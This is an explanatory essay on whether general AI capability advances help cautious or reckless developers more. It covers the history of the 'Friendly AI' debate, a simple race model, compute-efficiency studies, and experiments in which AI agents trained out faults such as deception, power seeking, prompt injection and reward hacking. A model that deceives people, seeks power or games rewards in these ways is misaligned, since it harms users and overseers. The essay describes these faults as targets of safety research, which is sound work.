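# Whether AI capability advances help careful developers more than careless ones

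## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Results in artificial intelligence research spread. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model will work for any developer with the staff and hardware to apply it, whether or not that developer tests for dangers before release. Since the early 2000s, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have disagreed about whether such progress helps careful developers more than careless ones. Careful developers have a reason to push the field forward if they gain more from it, but if careless developers do, a careful researcher with a good idea may do better to keep it quiet or work on something else.

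A careful developer is a team that will accept delay or lower performance to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from its AI. The older literature calls this a Friendly AI team. A careless developer will accept little or no delay for safety. A general advance is a research result that improves what any team can build, whatever its attitude to safety. Such advances come mostly from *capability research*, which makes AI systems able to do more, or the same at lower cost. The cheaper training method is an example. *Safety research* makes AI systems less likely to cause harm or escape human direction. One example is a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its overseers. The two kinds of research overlap. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an online AI safety textbook, gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable but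 may also get better at deceiving people.

### Friendly and unfriendly machines

The dispute began with two terms for machines, "Friendly" and "unFriendly". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term described a machine's outward behaviour and didn't specify what inside the machine would produce it. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the same spring, applied "unFriendly" to the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

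By the end of the decade, the Hollywood villain was no longer part of the definition. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) defined Friendly AI by its motivations, which had to be benevolent and stay benevolent while the system improved itself. They imagined an AI making a million successive changes to its own code, each of which had to preserve its goals. They argued that an AI with the right goals should protect them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want people killed.

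On this account, an unfriendly AI could be dangerous without any ill will, because human survival takes energy and materials, and an AI with other goals may have other uses for them. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that a broad range of designs might look safe at first and still cause human extinction once they became powerful enough. If that is right, the people who build such an AI need not mean harm either. Whether the world gets a friendly or an unfriendly AI would depend on whether the team that builds it has done the extra work.

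### From machines to teams

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, distinguished "project friendliness", which concerns how the winners of a race to build new minds will treat the losers, from "product friendliness", which concerns whether those minds will cooperate with their creators or rebel. He asked Yudkowsky which of them worried him, and Yudkowsky replied without hesitation that it was product friendliness. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

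Hanson then argued that project leaders already have strong reasons not to build something that turns on them, so the main cause of failure would be poor judgement by leaders who are too confident that the system is under control. If every project agreed that the problem was very serious, each would isolate its creations, test them and slow down. The risk, in his view, therefore comes from the most overconfident leaders. Yudkowsky agreed that these leaders were a risk but denied that caution was enough. Without new mathematics for keeping an AI's goals fixed through self-modification, he wrote, "all good guys are helpless". A careful team can still fail, because care only gives it the chance to develop that mathematics.

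The institute's 2010 paper described an AI "arms race" in which victory might go to the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making an AI safe by handing results to a random project on the brink of disaster. He thought a safe AI would have to come from a project that had worked from the ground up with a "reasonable level of concern", which was far above anything he saw in the field.

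### Why progress might favour the careless

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. A general advance works for every team that gets hold of it. A training method gives the same result whatever its users think about risk.
2. A careless team can deploy its system as soon as the system works. A careful team must also make it safe, and satisfy itself that it is safe.
3. The advance brings a working system nearer for everyone, which leaves less time for that extra work. It need not make the extra work any quicker.
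4. A careless team that was behind may therefore finish first. If the first very powerful system settles what happens afterwards, the careful team's safer one arrives too late.

The second step involves the *safety tax*, which is the extra time or money a safe system requires, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. For example, a company might hold back a finished model for three months of testing, or add safeguards that reduce the model's performance by making it refuse some harmless requests.

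Yudkowsky met the argument early, as an objection to his own plans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he explained why he would not start writing code for a general AI before he knew how to make it safe. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied in the comments that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one. Legg argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods. It was therefore unlikely to build a powerful AI first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future at all.

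Yudkowsky's post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, includes a reply to objections of this kind. He wrote that people who warn that careless projects "will beat you to the punch" can vividly imagine a rival's headline but cannot quite imagine killing everybody by their own mistake. That may well be true, but it is a claim about their motives and doesn't answer Legg's point about timing.

A more substantial disagreement in the same comments was about whether a team could add safety to a finished system. Yudkowsky thought it could not; he saw Friendly AI as ordinary AI research with large parts of the design space ruled out as unstable. A later commenter, Kingreaper, was more hopeful and suggested that if one group finished the safety theory at about the time another finished a powerful system, the two might to some extent be combined. If a team can add safety to almost any design, every general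 advance at least saves the careful team some building, but if safety rules out most designs from the start, an advance in one of the excluded designs helps only the teams that were going to ignore the problem.

The third step depends on whether an advance changes the order in which developers finish or only when they finish. It also depends on how much general progress speeds up safety work. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that safety work gains less from a larger and faster field because it has to proceed more serially, with each insight building on the last.

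Hanson disagreed with the fourth step. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had a long head start and a plan for tools that would help his team build better tools. But his team displaced nobody, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which no small group can accumulate alone. Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because better AI would directly help with the work of improving AI. Hanson understood him to mean that a single AI might go from unnoticed to dominant within weeks.

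One analogy cannot settle that, and Engelbart's tools did not do research by themselves. But the exchange shows how much the argument depends on what a developer gains by finishing first. A careful team that arrives a few months late loses some customers if several developers reach powerful AI at about the same time and keep one another in check, but it loses any say in the outcome if the first to arrive decides everything.

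### Careless is not malicious

*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes intentional misuse, such as turning AI into a weapon or a tool of social control, from catastrophic accidents with systems whose values do not match humanity's. Popular talk of "good guys" and "bad guys" conflates these two problems.

A malicious team wants an AI that will help it harm or dominate others, so a perfectly obedient AI suits it better than an unruly one. A careless team wants much the same outcome as a careful one. It would use a safety method that took no extra time, money or effort, and evidence of danger might change its mind, but it will not wait. A company that cuts its testing short because a rival launches next week is careless in this sense, even if its staff are decent people.

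Careless developers can also feel that they are being prudent, and Yudkowsky used himself as an example. In the late 1990s he drew up proposals for a general AI, and he remembered making careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. In late 2002 he concluded that the proposals would have been deadly, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything.

### The hope of getting there first

Many safety-minded people have nevertheless gone into capability research, hoping that a careful team that advances the field can gain a *lead* over other developers. If the nearest rival needs six months to match a laboratory's best model, the laboratory has a six-month lead and can spend some of that time on safety. A lead can also be measured in capability. For example, the laboratory's model might complete 80 of 100 test tasks while the rival's completes 60. The two measures can diverge, because the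 same gap in capability takes fewer months to close when the whole field speeds up.

The team may also gain influence. Strong researchers want to work where the best models are, customers pay for them, and officials who write rules consult the people who build them. A safety group with no models has a harder time getting people to listen to its views on how others should train theirs. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, treats a victory for "the good guys" as a fallback if something better can't be achieved.

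MIRI once held a pure form of this hope. Wei Dai (2025), in *relitigating the race to build friendly ai*, recalled that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a world-altering Friendly AI, either itself or through something very like it. Dai had argued against the plan since 2004 and still thinks it was bad, even given what people knew at the time. He argued that a small team that needs both speed and secrecy cannot get its work properly checked. Even when cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to inspect, others have found flaws years later. He added that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless.

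That bias matters because the reasoning behind the hope is not foolish in itself. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 paper, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post that a team may rightly drop a precaution if doing so improves its chance of beating a more reckless rival by enough to outweigh the added risk that its own success turns out badly. But teams make this calculation about themselves, and Shulman wrote that it goes wrong when people make it in a biased way.

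*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the winning developer's good intentions and professed care won't help, because nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to make a superintelligent one safe. That conclusion depends on how hard the technical problem is. If care improves the odds even modestly, it still matters who is ahead.

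Efforts to influence AI development may also speed it up. According to an article that Dai cites, Legg first encountered the idea of artificial general intelligence in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and he co-founded DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. One commenter on Dai's post doubted that MIRI's plan to build an AI sped anyone up, but thought the talks and introductions quite possibly did. The same publicity also helped create the field of safety research, and the commenter could not decide whether it was good on balance.

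### Speeding up the right things

Both sides of this argument treat progress as speeding up or slowing down as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named another possibility, *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, a funder who expects AI models to work unsupervised for days at a time can pay now to develop ways of monitoring them, so that the monitoring is ready before the models are. *Creating Friendly AI* already leaned toward this approach in 2001. Its policy chapter marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

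Bostrom's principle is hard to apply to a general advance in AI capabilities. Such an advance is neither protective nor dangerous by nature, and it makes both monitors and the systems that need monitoring easier to build. To apply the principle, one has to know who will use the advance, how soon, and for what.

### From "Friendly" to "cautious"

The vocabulary changed as the discussion moved from imagined projects to companies. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the Singularity Institute's mission shifted between 2000 and 2012 from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* uses "friendly" without its technical meaning when it relays the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that criticism of AI progress will discourage the most "friendly and careful" companies and let the "reckless ones" arrive first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder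 of GiveWell who later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote of "cautious" and "incautious" actors.

Newer terms such as "cautious" imply less than "Friendly AI team" did. The older term named a group after the result it hoped for, though the group could still build something lethal. Dai thinks MIRI might well have done so if its ideas had come closer to working. "Cautious" describes conduct, which is a matter of degree, and an outsider can ask how many months a company has actually given up to be careful. It remains a separate question whether developers really fall into two groups, and whether they stay in them when a rival pulls ahead.

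In 2008 Legg told Yudkowsky that a cautious team would probably never be in the lead. But as of 2026, several of the laboratories that build the strongest models also say they are worried about catastrophe. With each new result, they have to decide whether to publish the method, sell access to a model that uses it, or keep both internal.

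## Does a result that every team can use leave their relative positions unchanged?

A method that works equally well for every team can still change their relative positions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a careful team needs 24 more months of capability work to build a very powerful AI, and then 5 months of safety work before it will deploy the system. A careless team needs 30 more months of capability work and skips the safety work. If nothing changes, the careful team finishes after 29 months and the careless team after 30.

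Now suppose that someone discovers a general advance. Its effect on the finishing times depends on what kind of work it shortens, and for whom:

| Advance | Careful team finishes (months) | Careless team finishes (months) | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 30 | Careful |
| Everyone's capability work goes 1.5 times faster | 21 | 20 | Careless |
| Capability and safety work both go 1.5 times faster | 19.3 | 20 | Careful |
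| Each team saves 6 months of capability work | 23 | 24 | Careful |
| Only the careful team's capability work goes 1.5 times faster | 21 | 30 | Careful |

Speeding up everyone's capability work puts the careless team ahead of the careful team because the careless team has more of that work left. The careless team saves 10 months and the careful team saves 8, while the careful team's safety work takes as long as before.

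An advance that saves each team 6 months leaves the margin at one month. A ready-made component, such as a cleaned-up set of training data, has roughly this effect if both teams would otherwise still have to build it. Better programming tools and cheaper experiments are more like the 1.5-times speed-up, since they affect all the remaining work.

### When the careful team still finishes first

Let C be the months of capability work the careful team has left, L its lead over the careless team in months, and S the months of safety work it must do afterwards. An advance makes capability work k times faster for both teams and safety work m times faster. The careful team then finishes after C/k + S/m months and the careless team after (C + L)/k. Subtracting C/k from both shows that the careful team finishes first only if

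L/k > S/m

The careful team stays ahead only if its lead is still longer than its safety work after the advance has shortened both. In the example, the lead (L) is 6 months and the safety work (S) takes 5 months. A common speed-up of 1.5 cuts the lead to 4 months, which no longer covers 5 months of safety work. The careful team would stay ahead if the same advance sped up its safety work by a factor of more than 1.25. Whether general progress speeds up safety work that much is an empirical question.

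The condition no longer contains C, so how far the teams are from finishing doesn't matter, as long as the careful team still has capability work to do. The 1.5-times speed-up puts the careless team one month ahead whether it arrives today or in month 20. If the speed-up arrives in month 25, the careful team has only safety work left and gains nothing, while the careless team finishes in month 28.3 instead of 30.

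Real leads may be about as short as the one in the example. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a plan in which a leading AI company spends a lead of 2 to 9 months on preventing misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In one scenario in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, competitors overtake the leader within 1 to 12 months. Both ranges are planning assumptions rather than measurements. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) imagines a control mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI works. With six months of such work to do, a company nine months ahead would still finish first if capability work sped up for everyone by a factor of just under 1.5. A company two months ahead would finish second even without a speed-up.

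### Safety work done earlier, and a careful team that starts behind

The condition assumes that safety work begins only when capability work ends. If a team can do some safety work earlier, only the remainder counts as S. Suppose the careful team can do 3 of its 5 months of safety work while building the system. With capability work sped up 1.5 times, it would then finish in 18 months, two months before the careless team.

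If all the safety work can run alongside the capability work, the careful team finishes when the longer of the two jobs ends. Faster capability work across the field can still put that team behind. A safety programme of 22 months causes no delay while the capability work takes 24. If an advance cuts the capability work to 16 months, the careful team must leave a working system unused for 6 months, and the careless team finishes after 20 months, two months before it. So C matters again, because the safety work can get done during the capability work.

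A careful team that starts behind has a negative L, and no common speed-up can put it first. Suppose it has 32 months of capability work left and the careless team has 30. With the 1.5-times speed-up, the careful team finishes after 26.3 months and the careless team after 20. Even if safety work became instant, the careful team would still need 21.3 months. To finish first, it would have to gain something that the careless team didn't. A private speed-up of about 1.3 times would be just enough, as long as it stayed private.

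The safety tax can also include lost performance, which the months in this example don't measure. Bostrom considered a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A chip that made both ten times faster would still leave the safe one a hundred times slower. He argued that in a close race, a developer that accepted such a handicap alone could lose its lead, whereas a developer well ahead might accept it for a while and look for a more efficient safety method.

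### The same method can be worth more to a richer team

The example so far assumes that both teams gain equally from a common advance. In practice, using a new method takes *compute* (the processing power needed to train and run AI models), data and skilled staff, and teams differ in all of these. If the careful team's capability work speeds up by a factor of 1.5 and the careless team's by only 1.2, they finish after 21 and 25 months respectively. If the careless team is better equipped and the speed-ups are swapped, the careful team finishes after 25 months and the careless team after 20.

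Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyzed what happens when training gets cheaper. They defined compute efficiency as the relation between a developer's spending on training compute and the resulting model's performance. It improves when chips get cheaper or algorithms need fewer operations. Training a system to label images in a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

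Pilz and colleagues distinguished two effects of efficiency gains. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance. They illustrated both with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some new capability. The investor can build it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the investor and the company have moved on to more powerful models.

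The same advance can therefore spread an existing capability widely and still let the biggest spender reach the next capability first. An article in Just Security made this argument about the Chinese developer DeepSeek's efficient models, saying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use the same gains on far larger clusters of chips.

Pilz and colleagues first assumed constant budgets and equal access to new methods. When they relaxed those assumptions, the leaders' advantage grew. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies also design some of their own chips and keep some of their methods private. OpenAI published the architecture of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no architectural details of GPT-4.

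A performance ceiling, by contrast, can let smaller developers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a large budget now adds almost nothing on that task. But a ceiling may not help smaller developers where only relative performance counts. In automated trading, for example, a firm with a tiny speed advantage can take most of the profit.

None of this depends on how cautious a developer is. The performance effect helps the best-funded developer stay in front, even if that developer is a company that cuts its safety tests short and the careful team is a university group. A careful developer may also choose to give up some of the benefit. Pilz and colleagues noted that the gap between leading developers and others could narrow if the leaders put safety ahead of capability.

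### Do shared ideas help small teams catch up?

Access to the same algorithms removes one source of inequality between teams. Bostrom expected that most of the remaining differences would then come from unequal access to compute and data, and that more developers would be close to the front. He argued that in a large enough group, at least one team would probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

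He also described a case where shared ideas help small teams more than large ones. Suppose a powerful AI requires several key ideas, and each researcher has a small chance of finding any one of them in a given year. A group of ten is up to ten times as likely as a lone researcher to find one particular idea, but up to a thousand times as likely to find three. If someone publishes two of the three, the group's advantage falls to about tenfold. Bostrom acknowledged that the model was too simple to be realistic. It ignores the cost of compute, so it fits best when every team already has enough compute and lacks only an insight.

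Language models have not developed under those conditions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements gave modest savings that were about the same at every scale they tested. The major exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

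Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help larger developers more. For a developer with a very small budget, the gain might have been only about 20 times. If that is right, k was far larger for developers with large budgets than for those with small ones, even though both could read the same papers.

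However, the study extrapolates a long way. Its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model, and its estimate is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. It also covers innovations only up to 2023 and leaves out the later shift to models that reason at length before answering.

A study of finished models suggests something similar. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each score came from compute, from progress shared across the field and from methods particular to one developer. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective over the period, but the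 compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and scale explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

Efficiency mattered more for lower-scoring models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally. So small developers have gained a great deal from better methods but have not caught up with the leaders. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the compute behind several proprietary models, though their main findings held without those estimates. They also left out reasoning models.

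### Copying from the leader

Some advances help the team that is behind more than the team in front. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examines whether clever methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A method that helps both companies equally cannot, because the gap stays tenfold. Copying published or leaked methods doesn't clearly favour the poorer company either. Richer companies also read the poorer company's papers and hire its researchers, and the poorer company still needs time and compute to get a borrowed method working.

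Distillation favors companies that are behind. Epoch AI uses the term loosely to mean training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets these companies benefit from training that somebody else paid for. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it, and stresses that the evidence is patchy. Smaller copies lose ability, and some do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. Leaders can also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

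A leader that does so can still use those models in its own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used reported gains in engineers' productivity to make a rough estimate of how much better models speed up AI research. They found that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. If that figure holds inside a single company, one with an internal model three points better than anything its rivals can use would do research about 30% faster than it could with their models, giving it a private k of 1.3. This applies only while the better model stays inside the company.

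### When a gap stops mattering

A small budget may eventually be enough for a given task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms give both more effective compute each year, but the frontier developer's grows faster. Fogelson and colleagues ask on which measures of performance the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero.

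The performance gap between the frontier developer and a slower one provably vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, because both developers approach the limit, even if the slower one takes longer. On a measure with no limit, and given some conditions on how smoothly it grows, the gap vanishes only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Measures such as the length of task a model can complete rise faster than that, so the frontier developer keeps an advantage.

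Whether a shared result changes developers' relative positions can depend on the measure, even when the models are the same. A programmer who wants an AI to complete a four-hour task reliably has little reason to prefer one developer's model once both succeed almost every time. But the frontier model stays better for someone who wants to hand over the longest project possible. These are long-run results, and Fogelson and colleagues noted that a gap may widen for years before it closes.

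Some dangerous capabilities are more like the four-hour task. If a model can already guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger. A careful developer might reach that point first and stay ahead on every harder task, but careless developers would still be able to reach the same capability as costs fell. If one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the least safe developer with access matters more than the leading developer. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that wide access may offer some protection if many safe systems can contain an unsafe one.

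## Does general progress speed up safety work as much as capability work?

When an advance speeds up capability work for everyone, a careful team with a short lead stays in front only if its safety work also speeds up enough to keep L/k greater than S/m. Yudkowsky has long doubted that it would. In a 2013 blog post, he wrote that a world with slower economic growth would probably have a better chance of building a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one.

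Economic growth pays for more researchers and more computers, and Yudkowsky expected unfriendly AI to benefit more from both. Many people can build different parts of a powerful system at once, and raw computing power can make up for gaps in their understanding. He thought a Friendly AI also needs mathematics that is harder to divide, because no one can start on the third insight until someone has found the second. He would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. He didn't recommend trying to slow the economy, which he thought would achieve very little and could be risky. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to help it grow.

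### Why extra staff cannot shorten a chain of insights

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, later illustrated the argument with invented numbers. In his example, *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of 180 separate five-year projects, which can all run at once if there are enough people. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the results of the one before.

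Four people can work on the four long projects at the same time and finish them in 25 years. In those 25 years, 36 others can finish the 180 short projects, doing five each. A field of 40 able researchers therefore finishes in 25 years, and a field of 4,000 would take just as long. With 184 people, the short projects end after 5 years, and everyone except the four people on the long projects has nothing to do for the next 20. Adding people does speed up a field with fewer than 40, since 20 people would need 50 years.

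Soares then supposed that powerful AI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. If a capability advance brings powerful AI two years closer, the alignment work finishes a year too late, even if the advance also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work. He was answering researchers who defend capability-advancing work on the grounds that it advances alignment even more.

Soares also imagined a conscientious capability researcher who expects the best scientists to turn to alignment once dangerous AI is close, so that a great many people would work on it in the few years left. He replied that the extra researchers would help only with work that could be divided among them. He thought it would be hard to get something like general relativity without one researcher spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Scientific fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas,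 which a later generation replaces. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

The argument depends on alignment containing 25-year projects, and nobody knows whether it does. Soares expected research on how existing models behave to divide well among researchers, because many people can observe the models. He expected the long chains of sequential steps to be in theoretical work on how minds pursue goals.

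### Replies to the argument

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought growth would have the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. For example, a researcher who no longer has to drive to work has more hours for research, which is like having a longer career before a newcomer has to start from scratch. This makes research less parallel, which should favour projects that are hard to divide among researchers.

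Her reply applies to advances that make each researcher faster. In Soares's example, if the advance that brings powerful AI forward from 26 years away to 24 also lets alignment researchers work 10% faster, the 25-year projects take 22.7 years and finish in time. Yudkowsky's argument applies to growth that mainly pays for more people and machines. A coding assistant makes researchers faster when most of their work is programming, but it does little for someone stuck on a conceptual problem.

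Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, objected in a comment on the 2013 post that Yudkowsky's argument needed five separate claims to be true. Two were that the goals of a self-improving AI will determine the long-run future and that growth matters mainly through its effect on AI research. Christiano did not see how anyone could give any of the five more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%.

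Yudkowsky answered that almost any event looks improbable if a critic splits one route to it into enough steps and leaves out the other routes. A list of everything a moon landing supposedly required would have made the landing look impossible. He dropped one of Christiano's five claims as irrelevant and merged two others. He then gave odds of 5 to 1 to 10 to 1 that the AI's goals settle the future, 2 to 1 to 4 to 1 that safety work is harder to divide up than capability work, and at least 10 to 1 on the claim about growth. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them, with 10 to 1 for the last, gives 50% to 66%.

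Neither set of odds is based on data, but even Yudkowsky considered the difference between safety work and capability work the weakest part of his case. He wrote that the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it. Christiano found the difference inherently implausible. He compared it to arguing that adding engineers to a dam project makes the team less likely to understand the dam before building it, because one of them may stumble on a crude way to build it. He also thought growth would improve education and public debate, making people more likely to delay a dangerous AI when they should.

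Christiano did not accept the asymmetry either in a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He expected many more machine learning researchers to work on alignment as its problems became obvious, and he thought increasing technical research by 10% would be extremely cheap. Another reply to Yudkowsky's post argued that extra funding could do more for safety research, which had very little money in 2013, than for the chip industry, which already had about as much as it could use. In Soares's terms, the field may still have had fewer than 40 people.

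### Does safety research need strong models to study?

Some researchers argue that capability research helps safety work because nobody can study an AI system before it exists. The 2022 forum post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* makes this case. Its author had stopped researching AI strategy after concluding that too much depended on what advanced AI would be like.

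Language models had since given researchers systems to experiment on. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, was using them in the hope that the lessons would carry over to more powerful systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, gave confident but nonsensical answers when it lacked the relevant knowledge. This gave safety researchers a simple example of something like deception. Capability researchers also had a reason to fix the problem, because they wanted accurate answers. The author added that if researchers delayed capability work while computing power kept growing, progress might later come in a sudden burst, with little time to learn from each new system.

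One commenter replied that the argument works only if capability research now makes later progress more gradual. If it merely brings powerful AI closer, the commenter said, safety researchers lose a few years of work. Another compared most AI experiments to running a new engine and noting only that it ran surprisingly well. Engineers would need temperature and pressure sensors inside the engine to find out why, and this commenter said most capability work adds nothing similar. The author answered that people need an engine before they can put sensors in it.

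Another commenter described the choice with made-up numbers. Safety researchers might have ten years but spend the first eight without the kind of system that will matter. Or they might have six years and be able to study that kind of system throughout. The six years are better only if a year of research without such a system is worth less than half a year with one. A year without one is probably worth more than that for theoretical work, but it may be worth almost nothing for work on how a particular kind of model lies.

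By 2022 some researchers already thought this case for capability research had weakened, since language models had given them plenty to study. It is weaker still in 2026. A new model can have faults that earlier ones lacked, but safety researchers are far from finished studying the models they have.

Not every safety researcher needs the newest model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said that people who develop alignment methods need good machine learning colleagues but don't have to be at the very front of the field. He said that people who make sure a company applies those methods do need to work inside the project that is building the most powerful system.

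### AI systems as safety researchers

Safety researchers can also use strong models as assistants or substitutes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

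A broader test followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten common faults out of small, freely available language models:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
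| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source provided does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
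| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A second copy of Claude checked the code. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

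Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined three to five tests for each failure so that a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. They threw out methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

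According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers to propose their own methods. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

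The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as direct. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas. The result is better evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that their ideas beat people's.

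In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best data set closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of that training, closes 72%. The experiment measured only those ten failures, so it does not show that Sonnet could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

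Each experiment took half an hour, many could run at once, and a score showed immediately whether an idea had worked, so this work was nothing like Soares's 25-year projects. Better AI models may well speed up safety work of this kind as much as they speed up capability work. But the agents can only improve a model on a fault that somebody has already learned to measure. The later title of Chen and colleagues' report, which includes "well-characterized", is therefore more accurate than the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

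The study also bears on whether safety research needs frontier models. The agents repaired small models that anyone can download, but ran on one of the stronger models then available. A careful team without access to a model that strong would have gained much less.

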